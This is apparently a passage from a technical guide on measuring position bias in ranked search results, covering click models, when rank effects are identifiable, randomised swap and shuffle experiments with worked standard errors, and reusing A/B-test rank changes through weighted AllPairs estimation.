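Trust bias breaks the condition that relevance does not change with rank. In the earlier example of shoppers who trust the order, every shopper looks at both lamps, so the relative propensity of rank 2 is 1. If chance decides which lamp goes on top, the mean CTRs are 0.56 and 0.45 and the ratio is 0.80. This ratio correctly measures position bias for the two lamps together, because they lose a fifth of their clicks when they move down. But the loss isn't caused by a difference in examination, and the ratio won't apply to other items, since the weaker lamp loses a larger share of its clicks than the better one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel suggest extending the model so that the chance of a click after examination can also depend on rank.

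Mistaken clicks don't bias the ratio if they are equally common at every rank. If users click 10% of the irrelevant results they look at, those results behave as though they had a relevance of 0.1, which cancels in the ratio like any other relevance. Agarwal and colleagues added varying amounts of such clicks to simulated data, and their estimates of the position-bias curve stayed stable.

Examination can depend on where the ranked block is on the page as well as on an item's rank. Beyza and colleagues point out that another system may move the whole block, which changes the chance that customers see any of it. Suppose the block is at the top in half of all visits, where customers examine the first two ranks with probabilities 1 and 0.5. In the other half it is far down the page, and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.27, because few customers scroll that far but those who do tend to keep reading.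 The averages are 0.65 and 0.385, so a randomised experiment would give a ratio of 0.59, although the true ratio is 0.5 when the block is at the top and 0.9 when it is far down. If moving the block had reduced both probabilities by the same factor, the ratio would have been 0.5 in all visits.

The curve can also differ between devices. On eBay's mobile app, Aslanyan and Porwal found that the estimated propensities dropped sharply near rank 25, recovered at rank 40, dropped again around rank 65 and recovered at rank 80. The app loaded results 40 at a time, and they suggest that people scroll quickly past the end of each batch and pay attention again when a new one appears. The website showed 50 results per page and had no such dips. A single curve for both would make the dips too shallow for the app and add dips that the website doesn't have.

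Neighbouring items affect an item's CTR whenever users stop at the first good result, and a swap always changes what is above at least one of the two items. In the earlier cascade example, Lamp A had a relevance of 0.6 and Lamp B had 0.3. Ordering the two at random gives mean CTRs of 0.45 at rank 1 and 0.27 at rank 2, a ratio of 0.6. But shoppers look at rank 2 in 70% of searches when B is on top and in 40% when A is on top, which averages 55%. The ratio is too high because more shoppers look at rank 2 when the better lamp is there.

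Competition between items can make rank seem to affect clicks when it doesn't. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) considers users who look at the whole list and then choose one item. The probability that they choose an item is its relevance divided by the total relevance of everything on the list. Suppose a lamp with relevance 0.2 first appears at rank 3, in a list where the other lamps' relevances add up to 0.8. Later the shop sells out of the best lamps, the relevances of the others add up to only 0.3, and the lamp moves to rank 1. Its CTR rises from 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Dividing the first CTR by the second gives rank 3 a propensity of 0.5 relative to rank 1, although rank doesn't affect these users' choices. Swapping two items within an otherwise unchanged list would avoid this mistake, since the competition would stay the same.

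The two kinds of neighbour effect also differ in whether an analyst could correct for them. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* examines methods that adjust each click or missing click separately and then average the results. It proves that these methods can recover relevance only if an item's click probability is a linear function of its relevance, given how the item was displayed. Cascade clicks meet this requirement because the chance that a user reaches an item depends only on the items above it. An analyst could correct for them with a number that depends on those items, rather than a single number per rank. When a user chooses one item from the whole list, the requirement isn't met, because the item's relevance is divided by a total that includes it.

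Comparing CTRs from different periods can mislead in a similar way. Suppose every shopper looks at rank 1 and half look at rank 3. A lamp is at rank 3 in October, when its relevance is 0.2, and at rank 1 in December, when people are buying presents and its relevance is 0.3. Its CTR is 0.1 in October and 0.3 in December, so the ratio is 0.33 instead of 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues call it crucial that the choice of ranker not affect which queries and users it receives. An A/B test meets this condition because it assigns traffic to rankers at random. If the rankers replaced one another over time, the analyst has to judge whether queries and users changed much in between. Agarwal and colleagues made a milder assumption of this kind in their Google Drive comparison, where the swap experiment took place at a different time and used a different ranking function. They considered it reasonable to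 assume that the curve had not changed.

Even users who arrive at the same time can differ in how far down they read. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) observes that existing methods implicitly treat clicks as if one "average" user had made them. Suppose half of shoppers are patient and half are hurried. Everyone looks at rank 1, but 90% of patient shoppers and only 10% of hurried ones look at rank 2, so half of all shoppers look at rank 2. If lamps have a relevance of 0.6 for patient shoppers and 0.2 for hurried ones, the CTRs are 0.4 at rank 1 and 0.28 at rank 2. The ratio is 0.7 rather than 0.5 because patient shoppers make most of the clicks. Random assignment of items doesn't fix this. If both groups found the lamps equally attractive, the ratio would be 0.5, which is the average across all shoppers but not the rate for either group.

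Logging errors are easier to prevent than differences in behaviour, but they can be just as damaging. For example, if a lamp with a relevance of 0.3 appears at rank 5 in 1,000 searches and half of the shoppers scroll down and see it, it gets 150 clicks. A log that counts an impression for every page view gives a CTR of 0.15, half of what the lamp would get at the top. If the log counts an impression only when the lamp comes into view, the CTR is 150/500 = 0.3, and the position effect disappears from the CTR. The recorded rank can also be wrong. If the log numbers only the shop's own items and skips advertisements, the item it lists at rank 5 will sometimes be in sixth place on the page, and the estimate for rank 5 will mix the two places.

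An analyst can detect some of these failures from the log, for example by checking whether strong and weak items give the same ratio, as they should under the position-based model.

### Which ranks can be compared

An ordinary log rarely shows the same items at every rank. It doesn't have to, because ratios can be multiplied. If Lamp A has appeared at ranks 1 and 2, and Lamp B at ranks 2 and 3, then

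p_3 / p_1 = (p_2 / p_1) × (p_3 / p_2)

where A's clicks give p_2/p_1 and B's give p_3/p_2. No item needs to have appeared at both rank 1 and rank 3. This is useful because most items move only a short way. For the two rankers they compared on Google Drive, Agarwal and colleagues found 92,343 pairs of a query and a result that could appear at both ranks 4 and 5, but only 244 that could appear at both ranks 1 and 5.

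A graph can show which ranks a log can compare. Each rank is a point, and two points are linked if some item appeared at both ranks for the same query. Chen and colleagues prove that the curve and the relevances are identifiable, apart from their overall scale, if and only if every point can be reached from every other by following links. An item can link two ranks only if its relevance is above zero, because an item that never gets clicks at either rank provides no information about the difference between them. Random assignment also links two ranks, even if no query repeats, because it gives the items at both ranks the same mean relevance.

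The proof that links are enough starts by supposing that two different sets of values fit the same log. Call them p and r in one set and p′ and r′ in the other. For an item that appeared at ranks s and t, both sets must give the same click probabilities:

p_s × r = p′_s × r′ and p_t × r = p′_t × r′

It follows that

p′_s / p_s = r / r′ = p′_t / p_t

Changing from one set of values to the other therefore multiplies p_s and p_t by the same factor. If another item links rank t to rank u, p_u must be multiplied by that factor too. When the links join all the ranks, the whole curve is multiplied by the same factor, and setting the value for rank 1 to 1 removes this factor.

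If the points form separate groups, nothing forces the groups to change by the same factor. Imagine a shop that sometimes swaps its top two lamps and sometimes swaps the two below them, but never moves a lamp between the pairs. Its log shows that Lamp A has a CTR of 0.40 at rank 1 and 0.20 at rank 2, and Lamp C has 0.12 at rank 3 and 0.06 at rank 4. Both of these explanations fit perfectly:

| | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_4 | Relevance of A | Relevance of C |
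|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Explanation 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The ratios p_2/p_1 and p_4/p_3 are both 0.5 under either explanation, because each ratio stays within a linked pair. The explanations differ in how much less often shoppers look at the lower pair and in which lamp is better, so a shop that picked the wrong curve could put its lamps in the wrong order. A million more searches of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because they would only confirm the four CTRs.

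We could tell which explanation is right by showing Lamp C at rank 2 for a while. Its CTR there would be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 under the first explanation and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 under the second. Chen and colleagues point out that if a log's ranks fall into K separate groups, joining them takes only K − 1 such moves, far fewer than shuffling results for every query would require.

Some moves are more informative than others. In their analysis, the uncertainty of a link after a given number of impressions grows with

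1/CTR_s + 1/CTR_t − 2

where CTR_s and CTR_t are the item's true CTRs at the two ranks. For an item with CTRs of 0.4 and 0.2, this comes to 2.5 + 5 − 2 = 5.5. For one with CTRs of 0.04 and 0.02, it is 25 + 50 − 2 = 73, so the less popular item needs about 13 times as many impressions for the same precision. A single seldom-clicked item can connect two ranks in theory and still leave their ratio almost unknown in practice.

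An analyst who cannot move items can assume that two neighbouring ranks get equal attention. Setting p_3 equal to p_2 in the example gives the curve 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and a relevance of 0.24 for Lamp C, which also fits the log perfectly. But the estimate of 0.5 for rank 3 should be 0.4 if the first explanation is true, and is 2.5 times the true value if the second is. The assumption works best where the curve is nearly flat. Some methods instead treat similar items as if they were the same item.

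An unconnected log does not produce an obvious error. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis note that most existing methods return a single value for each parameter without indicating how reliable it is, even though many sets of values may explain the clicks equally well. The set an analyst gets can depend on the starting values of the calculation. A close fit to the clicks is therefore no evidence that a curve is right. When Chen and colleagues simulated clicks from a log with two separate groups of ranks, three widely used methods predicted the click rates almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.83 with the true values. After a swap that joined the two groups, the correlations were between 0.98 and 1.00. Treating two neighbouring ranks as equal instead raised all three to 0.975.

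The same condition applies to the additive version of the model. Hager and colleagues show that each separate group of ranks can then shift up or down by its own constant without changing any predicted click.

With only ten or so ranks, a large log will often be connected. Chen and colleagues tested two standard ranking datasets and found that both were connected when position was the only influence on examination. A log can become disconnected when an analyst wants a separate curve for each kind of page or result, because each combination of rank and kind is then a separate point. When Chen and colleagues divided the results into kinds at random, 20 kinds were enough to disconnect one dataset and 200 the other. They also combined position with the type of result, such as an ordinary link or a special panel, in TianGong-ST, a large public log of real web searches. This gave 20,704 points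 in 2,900 separate groups.

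## Running a randomised experiment

When an ordinary log doesn't link the ranks an analyst wants to compare, the system can link them by randomly reordering some results. This also gives the items at those ranks the same mean relevance, but some users see a worse list. Experimental designs differ mainly in how much they reorder the page.

Every design needs a slightly fuller log than usual. For each search, the system should record the order the ranker chose, the order the user saw, the length of the list, an identifier for the user, and the outcome of the random draw, including draws that left the page unchanged. This need not be much work. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes an experiment at Thumbtack, a marketplace for plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, which needed little extra tracking and computed its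 curve with ordinary database queries.

### Shuffling the top results

The most disruptive design randomly shuffles the top N results for a small share of searches. Each result is equally likely to appear at each of the N ranks, so the raw ratio CTR_k/CTR_1, computed on the shuffled searches alone, estimates p_k/p_1. A single experiment estimates this ratio for every rank down to N, and the log only has to record the displayed ranks and which searches the system shuffled.

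In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) measured how much randomising the results worsened search on two Google services, which search a user's own emails and stored files. Their measure was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the clicked result. A click at rank 1 counts as 1 and a click at rank 4 as 0.25, so the average falls when users have to look further down to find what they want. The table shows the change compared with the normal ranking.

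| Change to the list | Email | File storage |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top 3 (email) or top 5 (files) | −13.94% | −31.04% |
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | −6.80% | −12.44% |
| Swap ranks 2 and 3 | −0.56% | +3.75% |
| Swap ranks 3 and 4 | +0.20% | +1.09% |
| Swap ranks 4 and 5 | +0.38% | +0.36% |

Only the losses in the first two rows were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute the fluctuations in the other rows mainly to the small number of clicks at those ranks. The measure also leaves out users who gave up without clicking, because a search without a click has no reciprocal rank. An earlier Google paper, *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (2016), also relied on shuffled results. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* describes the effect on users who were shown them as strongly negative but gives no figure.

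Shuffling may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Demsyn-Jones argues that people who notice a senseless order may stop trusting it and read the list differently, so a shuffled list could give a different curve from the normal list. It is some reassurance that Wang and colleagues got closely matching curves from shuffling and from swapping neighbours in the Google data. But their lists had only about five results, and people might notice a random order more easily in a long list.

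Researchers still use the randomly ordered hotel lists that Expedia showed in 2012 and 2013. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022, revised March 2026) used 51,510 searches with these lists to study which hotels gain most from moving up. Cheaper hotels gained more, and so did hotels that people clicked and booked more often. The second finding is compatible with the position-based model, because Greminger measured the gain as a change in probability, not as a ratio. If a move up the list doubles the chance of examination from 0.5 to 1, the click probability rises by 5 percentage points for a hotel with relevance 0.10 and by 1 point for a hotel with relevance 0.02.

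A company may not need to randomise often. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026), which also uses the Expedia data, argues that position effects are a property of the page layout, so a platform can estimate them once and reuse the estimates as its products change. But Wang and colleagues note that position bias can change as the ranking system evolves.

### Swapping rank 1 with rank k

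In this design, the system exchanges the results at ranks 1 and k in a random share of searches and leaves the rest of the page alone. The analyst follows the items that the ranker put first. The direct estimator is

estimated p_k/p_1 = c_k / c_1

where c_1 is the CTR of those items when they stay at rank 1 and c_k is their CTR when they move to rank k. The log therefore has to show which item was originally on top. Each rank needs its own swaps, but all of them can share the same unswapped searches for comparison.

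*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* reports a seven-day randomised experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For each search, the system drew a rank from 1 to 21 and swapped the top result with the result at that rank. Drawing 1 left the page unchanged. The estimates were noisy, so the researchers smoothed them by blending in the ordinary CTR at each rank divided by the CTR at rank 1. This brought back some of the raw ratio's error.

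Only two results move, so users are harmed less than by a full shuffle. But one of the two is the top result, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the harm can be substantial when k is large. The best result might move to rank 20 and a poor one to rank 1. With a landmark rank further down the page, the top result would move only in the searches used to measure rank 1.

### Swapping neighbouring ranks

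A gentler design swaps the results at ranks k−1 and k, so that no result moves more than one place. Each swap gives the ratio p_k/p_{k−1}, and the chained estimator multiplies these ratios down the page:

p_k/p_1 = (p_2/p_1) × (p_3/p_2) × … × (p_k/p_{k−1})

Wang and colleagues collected a separate log for each pair. In their table, nearly all of the measurable harm came from swapping the top two results. They call this design RandPair, but *How to Measure and Mitigate Position Bias*, a guide for practitioners, uses the same name for swapping rank 1 with rank k.

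Thumbtack swapped no results in half of its traffic. It divided the other half equally among eleven swaps, ten of them between neighbours, from ranks 1 and 2 down to ranks 10 and 11. The eleventh swapped ranks 11 and 19 to measure the total decline over most of the second page, where neighbouring ranks differ too little to measure one by one. Demsyn-Jones chose rank 19 over rank 20 because results at the very bottom of a page get extra attention.

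In the half with swaps, the share of visitors who contacted a professional was 0.47% lower (p = 0.09), and the share who found a match was 0.46% lower (p = 0.14). Neither difference is significant at the 5% level. The differences are small partly because only one in eleven of these searches was set to swap the top two results. If swapping that pair caused the whole loss, doing so in every search would reduce contacts by about 5%.

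Because each swap took place in less than 5% of searches, most results at rank 8 were still the ones the ranker had put there. Pooling all clicks at each rank would repeat the error in the earlier example of two lamps with uneven impressions. For each pair of ranks, Thumbtack instead computed four CTRs:

- the upper result in its usual place
- the upper result after moving down
- the lower result in its usual place
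- the lower result after moving up

It averaged the two CTRs observed at each rank with equal weight, then took the ratio of the averages. It used only searches with enough results to fill both ranks, because people may be more willing to contact someone on a short list.

The resulting curve fell steeply over the first few ranks and then flattened, with a small rise at rank 10, the bottom of the first page. The company's earlier estimates from non-randomised data had greatly overstated position bias, as raw ratios usually do.

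### Flipping many pairs at once

*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) presents FairPairs, a method that can flip several neighbouring pairs of results on the same page. The system first chooses at random between two ways of pairing the results. It either pairs ranks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, or leaves rank 1 alone and pairs ranks 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. It then flips each pair with a probability of one half.

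About half of the results move, each by only one place, and the top two trade places in a quarter of all searches. Radlinski and Joachims designed the method to have little effect on quality, but judging by the Google figures, swapping the top two this often could harm users more than Thumbtack's occasional single swaps did.

The log must record which pairing was used. The method mainly produces preferences between items rather than a position-bias curve. A click on the lower result of a pair is counted as a preference for it over the one above. To compare Lamps A and B, an analyst compares how often users click A when it is directly below B with how often they click B when it is directly below A. Both lamps are measured in the lower position, so position affects them equally. Clicks on the upper result don't count, because people tend to read downwards and may never have looked at the lower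 one.

The analyst can also estimate a position-bias curve from the same log. Each pair is swapped half the time, so dividing the CTR at its lower rank by the CTR at its upper rank gives the ratio for those neighbouring ranks, as long as the analyst includes only searches that used that pairing.

Radlinski and Joachims tested FairPairs for three months on a search engine for arXiv, an archive of scientific articles. They also moved the result from rank 50 to a random position in the top eight, expecting it to be less relevant than the results around it. When it was the lower result in a pair, users clicked it less than the usual results. But when it was at rank 1 or 2, users clicked it in more than 5% of queries, compared with about 5% for the ordinary result at rank 5.

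The test also showed that a result was slightly more likely to get a click when the result above it was good. The cascade model predicts the opposite. Radlinski and Joachims suggest that a very poor result makes some people give up on the list. The quality of the result above had a much smaller effect than the result's own quality, so it did not reverse the preferences.

### Standard errors for the two estimators

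The approximate standard error of the logarithm of the direct ratio is

sqrt( (1 − c_1)/(n_1 c_1) + (1 − c_k)/(n_k c_k) )

where n_1 and n_k are the numbers of impressions in the two arms of the experiment. The variance of an observed CTR is c(1 − c)/n, and dividing it by c² gives the variance relative to the CTR itself, which is (1 − c)/(nc). The relative variances of two independent CTRs add up when we divide one by the other. We use the logarithm because a ratio can't go below zero, so its errors are lopsided on the ordinary scale.

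Suppose each arm has 10,000 impressions, and the CTRs are 0.30 at rank 1 and 0.12 at rank k. The ratio is 0.40. Its standard error is

sqrt(0.70/3,000 + 0.88/1,200) = sqrt(0.000233 + 0.000733) = 0.031

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 0.061 on the log scale. Dividing and multiplying 0.40 by e^0.061 gives an interval of about 0.376 to 0.425. Three quarters of the variance comes from rank k, which has fewer clicks.

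The formula assumes that the two arms are separate searches, which is true when the analyst follows the top item, since a search can show it at only one rank. In a shuffle, both ranks appear in the same search, and a click on one result may replace a click on another. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) describes this problem in marketplaces, where booking one option makes a user less likely to book the others on the list. If users never click more than once per search, the variance becomes 1 divided by the clicks at rank 1 plus 1 divided by the clicks at rank k. With 10,000 shuffled searches and the same CTRs, the interval widens slightly, to 0.374–0.428.

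Errors accumulate along a chain. Suppose the true curve is 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, and the items in every swap have an average CTR of 0.30 at rank 1, so that their CTRs at the next three ranks are 0.21, 0.15 and 0.12. If each neighbouring ratio has its own 10,000 impressions per arm, the variances are:

| Ratio | Variance of its logarithm |
|---|---|
| p_2/p_1 | 0.00061 |
| p_3/p_2 | 0.00094 |
| p_4/p_3 | 0.00130 |
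| p_4/p_1, chained | 0.00285 |
| p_4/p_1, direct | 0.00097 |

The chained estimate has a standard error of 0.053 and an interval of 0.360 to 0.444, although it uses 60,000 impressions and the direct estimate uses only 20,000. With 20,000 impressions in total, the chain's interval would be 0.334 to 0.480. However, the chain also gives the ratios for ranks 2 and 3, which the direct design would need more swaps to measure. Real chains are often less precise than this example because the ranker puts weaker items lower, and those items get fewer clicks at any rank.

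Systematic errors also multiply, and more data will not reduce them. If a fault makes every ratio between neighbouring ranks 3% too high, the estimate for rank 10, which is the product of nine such ratios, is 1.03^9 = 1.30 times the true value.

### Choosing the sample size for a low rank

With equal arms, the number of impressions each arm needs is

n = [ (1 − c_1)/c_1 + (1 − c_k)/c_k ] / s²

where s is the standard error the analyst is willing to accept. A value of 0.05 gives an interval of about 10% either way. If the CTR at rank 1 is 0.30, the requirements are:

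| CTR at rank k | Ratio | Impressions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 3,900 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 13,900 |
| 0.006 | 0.02 | 67,200 |

A company usually has plenty of unswapped searches, so the error from rank 1 can be almost zero. The swapped searches then need to produce about 1/s² clicks at rank k, or 400 clicks for 10% precision. With a CTR of 0.03, this takes about 13,000 swapped searches. The value of c_k is unknown before the experiment, but the ordinary CTR at rank k is a cautious guess. The item that moves down from the top is usually better than the one it replaces, so it should get more clicks and the experiment should need fewer searches than planned.

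Detecting a difference in position bias between two neighbouring low ranks takes much more data. In its planning, Thumbtack assumed that half of the observed drop in CTR between neighbours was due to position. Suppose the ordinary CTRs are 0.030 at rank 9 and 0.027 at rank 10, a drop of 10%. If half of that drop is due to position, the same items would get CTRs of 0.030 at rank 9 and 0.0285 at rank 10. An experiment would need nearly 200,000 impressions per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Demsyn-Jones concluded that Thumbtack could not measure neighbouring ratios on the second and third pages in a reasonable time. It is often better to measure fewer ranks with more data each and join them with a smooth curve.

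A recent experiment with AI search agents, which read search results and cite some of them, shows how unreliable small samples can be. *CITECHOICE* (2026) swapped pairs of results in lists of five and compared how often the agents cited them. Across the 50 pairs that involved rank 1, the higher place raised the citation rate by 16 percentage points. For the ten pairs four places apart, the estimate was 30 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 60. In a second set of 56 pairs, which also differed in the text the agents saw, the effects were close to zero, even for results at opposite ends of the list.

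### Faults and how to spot them

A correct random draw can still produce a bad comparison if something goes wrong between the draw and the log.

The simplest check for unequal assignment is to count the searches in each arm. If a system splits 20,000 searches evenly at random, each arm should usually be within about 140 of 10,000, so a split of 10,300 to 9,700 suggests a fault. A likely cause is short result lists. A search with five results can't swap ranks 1 and 8, and if it stays in the log as an unswapped search, the two arms will contain different kinds of queries.

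The arms should also match on anything the swap could not have changed, such as device or time of day. *Sequential Search Models* (2021) found that Expedia users who saw the random order were, on average, booking further ahead than those who saw the usual order, so chance alone may not have decided who saw which. This doubt applies mainly to comparisons between the two groups. Comparisons between ranks within the random group are safer, because chance could still decide each hotel's place.

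**Caching can undo swaps.** Browsers and servers store copies of pages, so a user may get a stored page in the old order after the server has recorded a swap. Suppose this happens to 20% of the swaps in the earlier example. The items recorded at rank k then have a CTR of 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.156, and the ratio is 0.52 instead of 0.40. One sign of this problem is a mismatch between the order the server recorded and the order the user's device reports. Another is a ratio closer to 1 for popular queries, if the system stores those pages most often.

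The variance formula treats repeat visits as independent, but ten searches by one person provide less information than ten by different people, as with the students in the eye-tracking study. The 44,399 queries in the FairPairs test came from 13,304 internet addresses, or about 3.3 per address. If an experiment with 3.3 queries per user assigns each user to one arm permanently, and the correlation between the same user's clicks is 0.2, the variance is 1 + (3.3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.46 times what the formula gives, so the true interval is about a fifth wider.

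An analyst can check whether repeat visits matter by resampling the data. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the intervals for their arXiv swaps from 1,000 random resamples. If resampling whole users gives a clearly wider interval than resampling single searches, repeat visits matter and the wider interval is the right one.

If the log omits results that users never scrolled to, the click-through curve will be too flat. When every search in the experiment has at least eight results, ranks 1 and 8 should have equal numbers of impressions, so a shortfall at rank 8 means the log is omitting some.

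Scroll records can't replace the experiment either. Thumbtack logs a result as viewed once it is fully on screen. Even in searches where users viewed at least ten professionals, contacts fell more sharply with rank than the company's own estimate of quality did. Demsyn-Jones notes that a visitor may scroll quickly past several professionals and seriously consider only some of them.

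## Using rank changes already in the log

Items often change rank for reasons unrelated to measuring position bias. Companies test new rankers against old ones, replace the ranker, sell out of products and add new products. Search engines also hold auctions to decide the order of their ads. An analyst can sometimes use these rank changes to estimate the position-bias curve without deliberately showing anyone a worse list. The main risk is that an item moved because it had become more or less attractive, so its clicks would have changed even at the same rank.

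### How an A/B test swaps items

In an A/B test, a company randomly sends each search to one of two rankers. Suppose the old ranker puts Lamp A at rank 1 and Lamp B at rank 2 for the query "desk lamp", and the new ranker reverses them. Because the ranker is chosen at random, so is each lamp's rank, just as in a deliberate swap. Agarwal and colleagues call using such data "intervention harvesting".

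For each pair of ranks k and k′, the analyst collects every query-item pair for which one ranker puts the item at rank k and another puts it at rank k′. Agarwal and colleagues call this an interventional set. If one ranker puts a lamp at rank 3 and the other puts it at rank 7 for the same query, the lamp belongs to the set for ranks 3 and 7. If both put it at rank 3, it belongs to no set and provides no information about position bias.

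This approach works even if a query appears only once in the log. Suppose a shopper searches for "green banker's lamp with brass base", and the test sends the search to the old ranker, which puts a lamp at rank 3. If the new ranker would have put that lamp at rank 7, it belongs in the set for ranks 3 and 7, even though nobody saw it at rank 7. The approach is therefore practical for services where few queries repeat, such as search over a user's own files. But the analyst has to know where each ranker would have put each item, so the company must either log both orders or keep the old ranker and its data usable.

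Each ranker must get the same mix of queries and users. Agarwal and colleagues write this condition as Pr(Q | f) = Pr(Q), where f is the ranker and Q covers the query, the user and what the user would find relevant. An A/B test could fail this condition if the company assigns users, rather than individual searches, to rankers. People who get poor results may search again in different words, which would give the worse ranker a different mix of queries. Using only each user's first query would prevent this.

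*Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) illustrates the condition with the example of a company that replaces its ranker. The log covers three periods, and the update leaves one result twice as likely to appear at rank 4 as at rank 5. If the queries are equally common before and after the update, the result's rank is as good as randomly assigned, with two-to-one odds in favor of rank 4.

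### Weighting for unequal exposure

Companies often give a new ranker only a small share of their traffic. Suppose the shop sends 900 of 1,000 searches for "desk lamp" to the old ranker and 100 to the new one, which swaps Lamp A and Lamp B. Lamp A has a relevance of 0.5 and Lamp B has 0.1. The examination probability is 1 at rank 1 and 0.5 at rank 2.

| | Impressions at rank 1 | Clicks at rank 1 | CTR at rank 1 | Impressions at rank 2 | Clicks at rank 2 | CTR at rank 2 |
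|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | 900 | 450 | 0.50 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Lamp B | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 900 | 45 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 0.46 | 1,000 | 70 | 0.07 |

The ratio of the pooled CTRs is 0.07 / 0.46 = 0.15, less than a third of the true value. This is the same error as in the earlier example of uneven impressions, and choosing the ranker at random does not prevent it.

Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by dividing each click by a weight:

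w(q, d, k) = the sum of n_i over all rankers i that put item d at rank k for query q

where n_i is the number of searches that ranker i handled. Lamp A's weight is 900 at rank 1 and 100 at rank 2, and Lamp B's weights are the reverse. The weighted clicks are

450/900 + 10/100 = 0.6 at rank 1

25/100 + 45/900 = 0.3 at rank 2

and their ratio is 0.5, as it should be. Here the weights do the same thing as averaging the two lamps' CTRs equally. When queries don't repeat, there is no CTR to compute for each item, but the weights still work. A click on an item in the place where only the new ranker puts it counts nine times as much as a click on an item in its usual place, which makes up for the smaller number of such impressions.

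The correction works for any set of items. An item's expected clicks at rank k are w × p_k × r. Dividing by w leaves p_k × r, and the set's total relevance then cancels in the ratio as before.

These weights correct for how often the system showed an item at a rank, whereas inverse propensity weighting corrects for how often users looked at that rank. The second correction requires the curve that the analyst is still trying to estimate.

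An uneven split makes the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on the few impressions in the smaller arm. The shop would need about 3.5 times as many searches with the 900-to-100 split as with an even one, by the same variance calculation as for a deliberate swap. Agarwal and colleagues found in simulations that uneven splits reduced accuracy only a little, but they used about 120,000 queries and a method that draws on many more pairs of ranks.

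### Combining every pair of ranks

An analyst can apply the direct or the chained estimator to the weighted clicks, but each ignores most of the data. The direct estimator uses only items that could have appeared at rank 1, and the chained estimator uses only items that moved by one place, so neither can use an item that moved from rank 3 to rank 7.

The AllPairs method of Agarwal and colleagues uses every interventional set at once. It chooses the values of p and r that maximise the following sum over all k and k′ that differ:

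c × log(p_k × r_kk′) + m × log(1 − p_k × r_kk′)

Here is what each part means:

- c is the weighted number of clicks at rank k on items that could also have appeared at rank k′.
- m is the weighted number of impressions of those items at rank k that got no click.
- p_k is the examination probability at rank k.
- r_kk′ is the average relevance of the items in the set, and it has the same value whether the items are at rank k or at rank k′.
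- p_k × r_kk′ is therefore the CTR that the position-based model predicts for these items at rank k.

The first logarithm rises with the predicted CTR, while the second falls. For a single set at a single rank, the prediction that best balances them is the observed weighted CTR. In the lamp example, each lamp contributes one weighted impression at each rank, so c = 0.6 and m = 1.4 at rank 1, and c = 0.3 and m = 1.7 at rank 2. The best predictions are therefore 0.6/2 = 0.3 and 0.3/2 = 0.15. Average relevance is the same factor in both, so p_2/p_1 must be 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. The analyst then discards the average relevances and keeps the curve.

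With more ranks, the sets can disagree. Suppose items that moved between ranks 1 and 2 give a ratio of 0.5, and items that moved between ranks 2 and 3 give 0.8. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 0.4 for p_3/p_1, but items that moved directly between ranks 1 and 3 might give 0.35. AllPairs fits one value of p per rank, so its estimate falls between 0.35 and 0.4, and larger sets influence it more. For ten ranks there are 45 sets with two CTRs each, and the method fits these 90 CTRs with 10 examination probabilities and 45 average relevances. Once the weighted counts are ready, the size of this calculation doesn't depend on the size of the log.

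The same impression can appear more than once in the formula, which otherwise looks like an ordinary likelihood. Agarwal, Zaitsev and Joachims (2018), in *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank*, note that one query and item can belong to several sets when three or more rankers put the item at different ranks. Because of this repetition, the standard errors that statistical software derives from a likelihood are unreliable, and it is safer to estimate them by resampling whole queries or users.

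Agarwal and colleagues also tested AllPairs on simulated clicks with a known curve. The chained estimator needed at least ten times as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the direct estimator was usually even worse. AllPairs was less accurate when the two rankers were almost identical, because few items moved, and somewhat less accurate when they were very different, because many items moved beyond rank 10 and out of the comparison. The simulated users followed the position-based model, so these results show how well AllPairs uses data but don't test whether real users follow that model.

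### Tests on arXiv and Google Drive

Between May and August 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on a search engine for arXiv papers, using three rankers of similar accuracy. They randomly sent about half of roughly 53,000 queries to an experiment that swapped the top result with the result at a random rank from 1 to 21. Each of the other queries went to one of the three rankers with no further change. Both ran at the same time, so a shift in what people searched for could not explain any difference between the curves.

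The AllPairs curve had the same shape as the experimental one and lay mostly within its 95% intervals, and the AllPairs intervals were substantially narrower. The swap experiment had only about 1,260 queries for each of the 21 ranks, and each query gave information about only one rank. In the other half, most results on every page were useful, because only about 7% of results had the same rank under all three rankers. Many results also moved several ranks. There were 2,015 pairs of a query and a result that could appear at both ranks 1 and 10, compared with 13,625 for ranks 1 and 2.

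Google Drive was a harder test because its two rankers were much more alike. The service shows up to five results in a panel while the user types. A two-week A/B test in April 2018 randomly assigned users to the current ranker or a new one and collected 877,689 queries. For about 75% of the queries, both rankers produced the same top five. In the remaining queries, about 75% of the results still had the same rank under both, so only about 6% of all results ranked differently.

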